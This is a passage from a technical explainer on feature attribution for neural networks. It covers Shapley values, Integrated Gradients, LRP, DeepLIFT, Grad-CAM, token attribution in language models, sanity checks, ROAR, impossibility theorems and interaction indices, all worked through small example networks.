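The sum covers every set S of the other input features, d is the total number of features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. If features are added in a random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly those in S come before feature i. In both A and B, the first input added contributes nothing and the second contributes 1. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

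Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can differ. At (1, 0.5), both networks output 0.5. The Shapley values are ¼ each, because removing either input makes the output zero. Integrated Gradients gives ⅓ to x1 and ⅙ to x2, because x1 changes twice as much as x2 along the part of the line where the output rises. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case and concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

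An exact calculation needs the output for all 2^d combinations of input features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible for more than 20. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) includes several faster approximations. One of them, KernelSHAP, is a version of LIME with no penalty and with the weights

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|)],

where |z| is the number of visible features and C(d, |z|) is the number of ways to choose that many. If the regression includes every combination, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, though in practice users run only a sample. The weights favour combinations with almost everything hidden or almost nothing hidden. According to *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which scores the question tokens and image tokens of vision-language models, a single feature's effect is most visible in these cases.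 The weight is infinite when everything or nothing is visible, which forces the scores to be complete.

Shapley values also depend on how they treat missing features. The interventional version replaces missing features with values from a baseline or from other examples, even if the resulting input is unrealistic. The conditional version averages the output over realistic inputs that have the same values for the features still present. Suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, and that both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. With baseline (0, 0), A's interventional values at (1, 1) are still ½ each, but computing them requires running A on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. The conditional values are ¼ each, because the average output is ½ and learning either input raises the expected output to 1.

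A network that outputs x1 and ignores x2 would also have conditional values of ¼ and ¼. So the conditional version can credit a feature that the network never uses if it occurs together with one that the network does use. The interventional version seems better for finding out what a network relies on, although it requires running the network on odd inputs. Researchers still disagree about which version to use in general.

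For a given v, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms. Besides completeness, these are symmetry (interchangeable features get equal scores), dummy (a feature that never changes v gets zero) and linearity. Linearity means that

score(aF + bG) = a × score(F) + b × score(G),

so if a system averages the outputs of two networks, its scores are the averages of theirs. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients was also the only method of its kind to satisfy a certain set of axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved corrected versions with additional axioms, such as a requirement that changing an input's units should not change its score. Even so, completeness and linearity can't settle the choice between Integrated Gradients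 and Shapley values, since both methods satisfy them and still disagree at (1, 0.5).

### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the units in the layer before, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and continues until it reaches the input. If unit i has activation aᵢ and connects to unit j with weight wᵢⱼ, a common rule is

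Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ))] × Rⱼ.

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zⱼ is the sum that enters the unit, including its bias. The small constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) set it to 0.001. LRP takes one forward and one backward pass. It has no explicit baseline, but in effect it measures contributions relative to zero.

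*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares LRP to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, because each layer should pass on as much relevance as it receives. Biases complicate this because they receive relevance too. When both inputs are 0.9, A outputs 0.8, and the rule above gives each input a relevance of about 0.9 and gives A's bias −1. The rule in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) leaves the bias out of the denominator, so each input gets 0.4 and together they receive the full 0.8.

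Users of LRP often combine several rules. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* applied the ε-rule near the output, a γ-rule in the middle layers and a third rule near the input. The γ-rule emphasises positive contributions by replacing each weight or bias w with w + γ × max(w, 0).

DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it requires a baseline and runs the network on both the baseline and the input. For each ReLU unit, its standard rule divides the change in the unit's activation by the change in the sum entering the unit. These ratios replace the gradients in an otherwise ordinary backward pass, and the resulting scores are complete.

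Grad-CAM produces a coarser heat map for image classifiers. It uses the last convolutional layer, which applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image. Each set of weights produces a grid of activations known as a channel. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the zebra logit F over the Z positions p in channel k,

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ_p ∂F/∂Aₖ(p),

and then combines the channels into a single map:

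L(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(p)).

Enlarging this map to the size of the photograph gives a smooth heat map. The method requires one forward and one backward pass and no baseline. The final ReLU removes any evidence against "zebra", and the values don't add up to the logit.

### Scoring the words behind generated text

A language model generates one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers usually run a standard attribution method at every step. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) does this with gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, producing a table that scores each input token's influence on each output token. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) instead averages LRP scores over the steps to get one number for each token in the prompt.

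In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that such scores are ambiguous unless the researcher specifies what question they are meant to answer. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict that "noir" comes next, but "black" accounts for its meaning. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a small open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, as it answered 120 questions. The tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the total attribution, and the question received 25%. The rest went to formatting tokens and the system prompt.

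The question may have shaped the model's own words, so these percentages don't show that the question mattered less than those words. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. The ranking also depended on whether the target was a token's logit, its probability or the logarithm of its probability. The correlations between these rankings were between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order.

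OLMoE also caused problems for completeness. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of units. The router can switch blocks abruptly along the line from the baseline to the input, making the output jump in a way that gradients don't capture. With 200 points on the line, the sum of the scores differed from the change in the output by a median of 47%. Keeping the routing fixed reduced this to 17%. The scores still ranked tokens better than chance in most tests, so incomplete scores may still be useful.

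*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a method for tracing influence that passes through earlier generated tokens. CAGE builds a graph in which each token is a node and each edge is an earlier token's share of the direct influence on a later one. Suppose a prompt word has a 10% direct share in the answer and a 90% share in an intermediate result, which has a 70% share in the answer. The word's total influence on the answer is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73. If W is the matrix of these shares and I is the identity matrix, the total influence of every token on every later one is W(I − W)⁻¹. Walker and Ewetz report average faithfulness gains of up to 40%. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) follows direct and indirect influence in a similar way for models that also take images.

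CAGE's attribution graphs have words as nodes, unlike the attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues drew for Claude, whose nodes are learned features. Walker and Ewetz say that CAGE does not directly interpret the model's internal computation. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which hides any word that made the answer less likely.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, keep the negative scores. They hold the model's response fixed and measure how much its log-probability changes when an end-of-sequence token replaces each of the prompt tokens under study. A backward pass then divides this change among the tokens, using slopes between the two runs instead of gradients. Attention requires an extra rule because it multiplies a matrix of attention weights P by a matrix of values V, and both can change at once. DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally:

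change in PV = (average P) × (change in V) + (change in P) × (average V).

The scores add up to the measured change, and the whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

Other researchers have questioned the fixed baseline or the linear approximation. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) measures how likely the response would be if the token in question could be anything in the model's vocabulary, instead of using a replacement token. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik and colleagues (2026) add the information lost when a token is masked and second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes.

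Random sampling creates a further problem for Shapley values, whose guarantees assume that the same input always gives the same output. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which guarantees still hold when a model samples its answers. For instance, an irrelevant word could receive a nonzero score only because the model answered differently on two runs.

### Identical functions, identical scores

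Implementation invariance requires a method to give identical attributions to networks that compute the same function. Gradients and Integrated Gradients satisfy this axiom because a function's derivatives don't depend on how a network computes the function. LIME and Shapley values satisfy it because they use only the network's outputs. Networks A and B produce the same outputs for inputs between 0 and 1, but by different mechanisms. A method that obeys the axiom and uses only inputs in that range can't distinguish their mechanisms, even with more samples or a better baseline.

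DeepLIFT and LRP break the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

The networks f and g give the same output for every input, and both output 1 at (3, 1). With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for f but 2 and −1 for g, where the threshold of 1 applies to x1 alone. Sarpong and Commey list both DeepLIFT and LRP as implementation-invariant under their standard rules, but this example, which can be checked by hand, contradicts their claim about DeepLIFT. DeltaTrace uses the same ratio as DeepLIFT for activation functions, so it would also score f and g differently. Grad-CAM can also violate implementation invariance, because its map depends on the activations in one layer.

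A method that breaks the axiom may still fail to detect a given difference between mechanisms. The scores below are for the input (0.9, 0.9), where A and B both output 0.8, with baseline (0, 0).

| Method | Score of each input in A | Score of each input in B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| LRP, ε-rule | about 0.9 | about 0.9 |
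| LRP, γ-rule with γ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.04 |

DeepLIFT distinguishes f from g, but only the γ-rule distinguishes A from B here. The γ-rule favours positive contributions, and the largest in B is the constant that B subtracts from, so most of the relevance goes to constants instead of the inputs. The low score, 0.04, reflects B's mechanism, but someone who saw only the score might conclude that B hardly uses its inputs. The score also depends on γ, which the user chooses.

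LRP also computes scores for hidden units on the way to the input, and these are more informative. In B, the ε-rule assigns 1 to the constant and −0.2 to the shortfall unit, which fits a network that starts at "yes" and subtracts. A heat map of the input does not show these scores. Even with them, one would have to intervene on the shortfall unit to find out what the network does without it.

Many different circuits can produce the same input scores. For example, DeepLIFT gives scores of 2 and −1 for g at (3, 1), and it would give the same scores for a network with no hidden units that outputs ⅔x1 − x2. Someone who had only those two numbers couldn't tell whether there was a hidden unit to ablate.

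## How far can attribution scores be trusted?

Input scores can't identify a circuit, but they might still correctly measure how much each input mattered. This is hard to check because trained networks don't come with correct scores to compare against. Researchers have therefore tested attribution indirectly, by comparing methods with each other, damaging the network, or deleting the highest-ranked inputs.

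Early comparisons gave reason for caution about attribution scores, because different methods can explain the same prediction differently. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna's team compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean the same order.

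Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, since Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can differ even when both are calculated correctly, as networks A and B showed. But someone who sees only one method's ranking can't tell how much of it comes from the network and how much from the choice of method.

### Randomising the weights

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true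 labels. They used Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks that classify digits or clothing.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps stayed almost the same when the whole network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using a trained model. An outline of a bird can look like a good explanation of the label "bird" even if it has nothing to do with the classifier.

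With Integrated Gradients, the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the sizes of the scores remained similar, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies an averaged gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so the photograph remains visible in the heat map whatever the gradient is. A heat map that shows only the sizes of the scores can also hide a reversal of every sign. If randomisation changed the output weight of A's hidden unit from 1 to −1, the scores at (1, 1) would change from ½ and ½ to −½ and −½, and the map would look the same.

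Later critics accepted that explanations should depend on the weights, but doubted that the test measured this well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had influenced the results. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network's map may highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where only part of the image mattered. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for an untrained one. They relied on example maps rather than similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network.

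Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that another test ranked attribution methods in nearly the opposite order to the weight randomisation test. They replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified influential regions much better than gradients or Integrated Gradients did, although they had done worse on the randomisation test.

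Part of the explanation is that gradients are noisy. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps partly by SSIM (structural similarity index), which is close to zero when two maps are unrelated, so a method that returned random noise would pass easily. The other part is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't use it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one such network and found that the logits still correlated with their original values. They concluded that the test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

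Researchers still use the test, and recent results show how much its outcome depends on the measure of similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between heat maps from before and after randomisation, which suggests that they barely changed, but an overlap of only 0.109 between their top tenths of regions, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes a method whose pixel rankings barely changed when the last three layers of a classifier were randomised (a correlation of about 1.00), while SSIM fell to around 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out, citing Binder and colleagues.

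### Masked inputs and retraining

Deleting the highest-scoring pixels seems a more direct test, since the prediction should get worse if those pixels mattered. But it could also get worse because masked images can be unlike anything the network saw in training. Training on ordinary photographs doesn't determine what a network does with one that is mostly flat grey.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this is. A ResNet-50 classifier correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, so the original network had failed mainly because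 the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

Networks A and B can illustrate the same problem. If someone "removed" x1 at (1, 1) by replacing it with 2, which is outside the valid range, x1 would seem to matter in A but not in B, even though the two networks agree on every valid input. LIME, occlusion and Shapley values all rely on altered inputs, so the problem can affect the scores as well as tests of those scores.

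Hooker and colleagues' solution was to remove and retrain (ROAR). They replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in every training and test image, trained five networks from scratch on the altered images, and measured their accuracy. The better the ranking, the more useful information this should remove, and the further accuracy should fall. They first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 input features, only four of them informative, and ranked the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features had been removed.

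They then tested 18 scoring methods on three collections of photographs. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than deleting pixels at random, and often did worse. SmoothGrad didn't help either, but two variants did far better than chance. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

Retraining creates a new difficulty, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledged, because the test evaluates retrained networks while the scores describe the original one. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, and a method correctly reports that A uses both. Deleting x1 and retraining would not reduce accuracy, because the new network could use x2 alone. This would show that x1 is redundant in the data, but it would reveal little about A.

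*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports a more damaging problem, that the shape of the deleted area greatly affects the result. A network retrained on photographs of birds with half of the pixels deleted individually at random reached 71% accuracy. With a single random rectangle of the same area deleted instead, accuracy was 28%. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a new network can compensate for scattered missing pixels but not for a large missing block.

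Blurring a heat map therefore tends to improve its ROAR result. Song and colleagues applied two kinds of smoothing to nine types of map, and the result improved in 74 of 81 comparisons with one and 76 of 81 with the other. ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such distortions, had the same bias, and its results improved in 76 and 78 of the 81 comparisons. Smoothing uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. In an extreme example, each input has two random pixels and the label always equals the first. A map that always ranked the first pixel higher would get a perfect ROAR result, whatever the network did.

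These findings weaken the case against gradients, whose maps tend to be speckled. They also weaken the case for the squared and variance methods. Hooker and colleagues noticed that those two methods tended to remove whole objects, so some of their advantage may have come from the shape of the removed region.

### The dispute over attention weights

An attention layer computes a weight λᵢ for each earlier token and outputs Σ λᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is a vector of information from token i. These weights seemed to give language researchers attribution scores without an attribution method, and many papers displayed them as an explanation of the output.

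In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. They found that the weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. For the same text, they could also find very different weights that produced almost the same prediction, which makes it hard to see why one set of weights should count as the reason for the prediction rather than the other.

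Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, without showing that a trained network would ever produce the altered weights. They therefore trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention. They also tested the weights in a simpler model that processed each word on its own, and it performed better with the original weights than with the substitutes. But on some tasks, a network with equal weights on every word did about as well as the original, so attention could hardly explain much there. In their view, an alternative explanation does not make the first one false, and whether attention counts as an explanation depends partly on what one expects of an explanation.

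The formula for attention gives a reason to be cautious about attention weights, because a token's contribution depends on both its weight λᵢ and its vector vᵢ. A token with a weight of 0.9 contributes little if its vector hardly affects the answer. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) therefore introduces Grad-ELLM, a method that combines the weights and vectors with the gradient of the next token's logit. In circuit analysis, attention weights are only a starting point for experiments, as they were for the name movers in GPT-2 small.

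### Measuring faithfulness in language models

Most tests of word scores also delete or keep words, so they too give the model unfamiliar inputs. Retraining a large language model for every scoring method would be very expensive, and users of a commercial model usually can't retrain it. One alternative is soft masking, which Zhao and Shan introduced in 2024. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and replaces the numbers that represent the other tokens with zeros.

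Two measures follow from this. Let D(keep) be the change in the model's next-token probabilities when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, D(remove) the change when they tend to go, and D(0) the change when everything goes. Then

sufficiency = max(0, D(0) − D(keep)) / D(0)

comprehensiveness = D(remove) / D(0).

Both should be high for good scores. The high-scoring words should be enough to preserve the prediction, and removing them should disrupt it.

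Huang and Chan noticed that these measures favour methods that give high scores to everything. If one method's scores average 0.8 and another's average 0.2, the sufficiency test keeps about 80% of the words for the first and 20% for the second. The first will probably look better even if it ranks the words badly. Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

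(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of tokens and sᵢ is the score of token i. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53. Taking square roots (α = ½) changes them to 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7 and keep the same order. Researchers can then compare methods at the same π and repeat the comparison over the whole range from 0 to 1.

With this correction, Huang and Chan tested Llama and Mistral models on classification and open-ended writing. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. They also distinguish letting attention adjust to the masked text from fixing it at its original values. Fixing it isolates the effect of the words' content but leaves out their effect on where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs leave out the same effect.

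The correction makes comparisons fairer, but the inputs are still unrealistic because each random draw blanks out some tokens completely. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, face a related problem with models they can access only through a text interface. They train a second, smaller model to judge which prompt sentences fit a given response, and they periodically send masked prompts to the original model and update the smaller one on the new responses. The smaller model learns how the original responds to masked prompts, though these may still be unusual inputs for the original.

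Nguyen adds that a test has to match the question the scores are meant to answer. If the scores explain how the prompt led to a particular response, the test should mask parts of the prompt and measure the probability of that same response, because generating a new one would answer a different question. In Nguyen's experiments on OLMoE, Integrated Gradients beat random rankings for 91% of the target tokens when the top tokens were deleted and for 78% when they were added back. Beating a random ranking is a weak test, however. The gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output correlated only weakly with performance on these tests (−0.26 and −0.22).

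### An impossibility theorem

People who read attribution scores usually want to know what would happen if the input changed. A rejected loan applicant may ask whether raising some input, such as income, would help, a problem known as algorithmic recourse. A hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the model's diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that scores from a large family of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can be no better than guessing for such questions.

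They treat the task as a choice between two hypotheses about the model near an input x. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises as input feature j increases, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the scores and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping it, in the worst case over all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, in the worst case over all models for which the alternative is true. The theorem states that

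specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always rejecting gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No way of interpreting the scores can improve on this trade-off.

The theorem requires the method to be complete and linear. With several baselines, completeness refers to the model's average output on them. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that feature j can vary within some interval around its current value, and that the baseline lies outside that interval at least some of the time. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near x with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

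The proof constructs models that behave in opposite ways near x but have the same score. It is enough to consider models that depend on feature j alone. Linearity reduces the problem to one input, and completeness then fixes the score as the output at x minus the output at the baseline. The slope at x plays no part in it. Take these two functions, with x = 1 and a baseline of 0:

P(x) = x

Q(x) = 2x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.75)

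P and Q both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so every complete method gives each a score of 1. But Q peaks at 1.5 when x = 0.75 and then falls, so a small increase from x = 1 raises P and lowers Q. Suppose a user who sees a score of 1 rejects the hypothesis "rising" with probability r. The hypothesis is true for P, so specificity is at most 1 − r, and false for Q, so sensitivity is at most r. Their sum is therefore at most 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour and any value of the score.

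The theorem is about what a user can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered an average over simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They state that at x = 1, any complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, provided the average of Xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline distribution has mean 0 and an average X² of 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The score is negative while the slope is positive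 whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

However, the stated condition is not quite sufficient for the 25% lower bound. A single baseline at 0.8 meets the condition, since 0.8² = 0.64, but the score is then 0.36a − 0.2 and has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. The bound holds if the baseline averages zero, as it would for centred inputs.

### Eight datasets

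Attribution scores might be more reliable on trained networks than on these constructions, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (digits, clothing and small photographs). They trained ten networks on each dataset and selected 20 test examples. To establish the right answers, they changed one input feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They then tested whether the scores could predict which direction raised the output and whether the feature had an unusually large effect.

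SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to zero. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance, but they also failed in many cases. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for the gradient at one point to predict the output a little further away.

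The experiments test small changes around one input, which favours gradients and LIME. SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with a baseline that may be far from it, and the experiments don't show that they fail at that comparison. The image experiments also scored single pixels, whereas people tend to look at whole regions of a heat map. But people use SHAP to decide which input to change, and the results are strong evidence against doing so without a further check.

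### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem doesn't apply if the possible models are sufficiently restricted. For example, the usual methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that aren't both complete and linear, such as the gradient. The gradient reliably distinguishes between P and Q, whose slopes at x = 1 are 1 and −2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always identify whether an output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, but how small depends on the model.

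Nguyen points out that the theorem also doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, where the method isn't complete. That doesn't make the scores reliable, since a method can break one of the theorem's assumptions and still produce misleading scores.

A more dependable option is to skip the scores and query the model. To find out whether a watermark matters, one can change it many times and see whether the output moves. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this takes if the output can change at most L times as fast as the input. Suppose the feature either has no effect within a distance δ or changes the output by at least ε somewhere in that range. With n random queries, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

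1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and they estimate that a ten-pixel watermark would take roughly 20,000 for a chance above 90%. Limiting how fast the output can change makes this guarantee possible, but complete and linear scores remain unreliable because the models in the proof can obey the same limit.

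Queries reveal only what a model outputs, however, so they can't distinguish A from B on inputs between 0 and 1.

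## How can features that matter only in combination be found?

Attribution can give identical scores to two networks that use their inputs in opposite ways. For inputs of 0 or 1, Network A computes AND, and a third small network, with output 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), computes OR. At (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give each input a score of ½ in either network. These scores don't show that neither input has any effect without the other in AND, whereas either input is enough in OR and the second adds nothing.

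The interaction between two inputs separates these cases. It is their joint effect minus their separate effects:

interaction = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

| Function | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Scores at (1,1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ | −1 |
| Average | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ | 0 |

An interaction is positive when inputs have more effect together than separately, and negative when their effects overlap. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds in one photograph, which a vision-language model described as a dog playing with a basketball. Interactions were positive between patches showing the dog and patches showing the ball, but negative between patches showing different parts of the dog, since one part already reveals most of what another would.

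### Groups of more than two

With more inputs, the interaction within a pair can depend on which other inputs are present. Suppose a network outputs 1 only when three inputs are all 1. The interaction between x1 and x2 is then 0 if x3 is absent and 1 if x3 is present. In general, the interaction within a group S, when a set T of other input features is present, is

Δ_S(T) = Σ_{W ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |W|) v(W ∪ T),

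where v is the output when only the listed features are present. For a pair, this is the four-term formula above.

An interaction index combines these values into one number for each group, and the indices differ mainly in how they weight the possible sets T. The Möbius coefficient uses only the empty set. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every T equal weight. The Shapley interaction index treats the group as a single feature, adds the features in random order, and averages Δ_S over the sets of features that come before the group. For a group of one feature, it equals the ordinary Shapley value.

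The Shapley interaction index is not complete, because its scores don't add up to the change in the output. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) shows that this can exaggerate interactions or give them the wrong sign. It proposes a complete index in which the user chooses a maximum group size k. The score of a group smaller than k is its Möbius coefficient, and the scores of groups of size k also include the effects of all larger groups. *Faith-Shap* (2022) proposes another complete index, which extends the regression behind KernelSHAP. It adds a term for every group of up to k features and finds the coefficients that best predict the outputs on masked inputs.

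The indices give different scores even for the three-input AND. These are their scores at (1, 1, 1) when limited to single inputs and pairs.

| Index | Each input | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | ¼ | ½ | 2¼ |
| Shapley interaction | ⅓ | ½ | 2½ |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | 1 |

A reader might wrongly conclude from the negative Faith-Shap scores that each input lowers the output by itself. These scores only compensate for pair terms that are too large when just two inputs are present. If k were 3, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap would both give the triple a score of 1 and everything else 0. A small k therefore saves effort but can misrepresent a larger interaction as several smaller ones.

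Raising k quickly becomes infeasible. An input with 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five, and one with 1,000 words has more than 8 trillion groups of five. Exact indices, like exact Shapley values, need the output for every combination of features. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier general-purpose methods at roughly 20 features.

### Using gradients or weights instead

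Access to the network's internals can reduce this cost. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, noticed that an Integrated Gradients score is itself a differentiable function of the input, so they could apply Integrated Gradients to it a second time. Their method, Integrated Hessians, measures how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ, for i ≠ j.

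The second derivative measures how the gradient for one feature changes as another varies. Feature i's separate effect is its original score minus its interactions with all the other features. The separate effects and interactions add up to the change in the output from the baseline.

ReLU networks have a second derivative of zero everywhere except at their kinks, where it is undefined. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), without retraining. Here β is a fixed setting that controls the smoothing, not the variable in the integral. With very light smoothing, Γ₁₂ at (1, 1) is about 0.17 for AND and −0.17 for OR. The signs match those from the four-term formula, but the sizes differ because the method divides the effect differently between the separate and joint parts.

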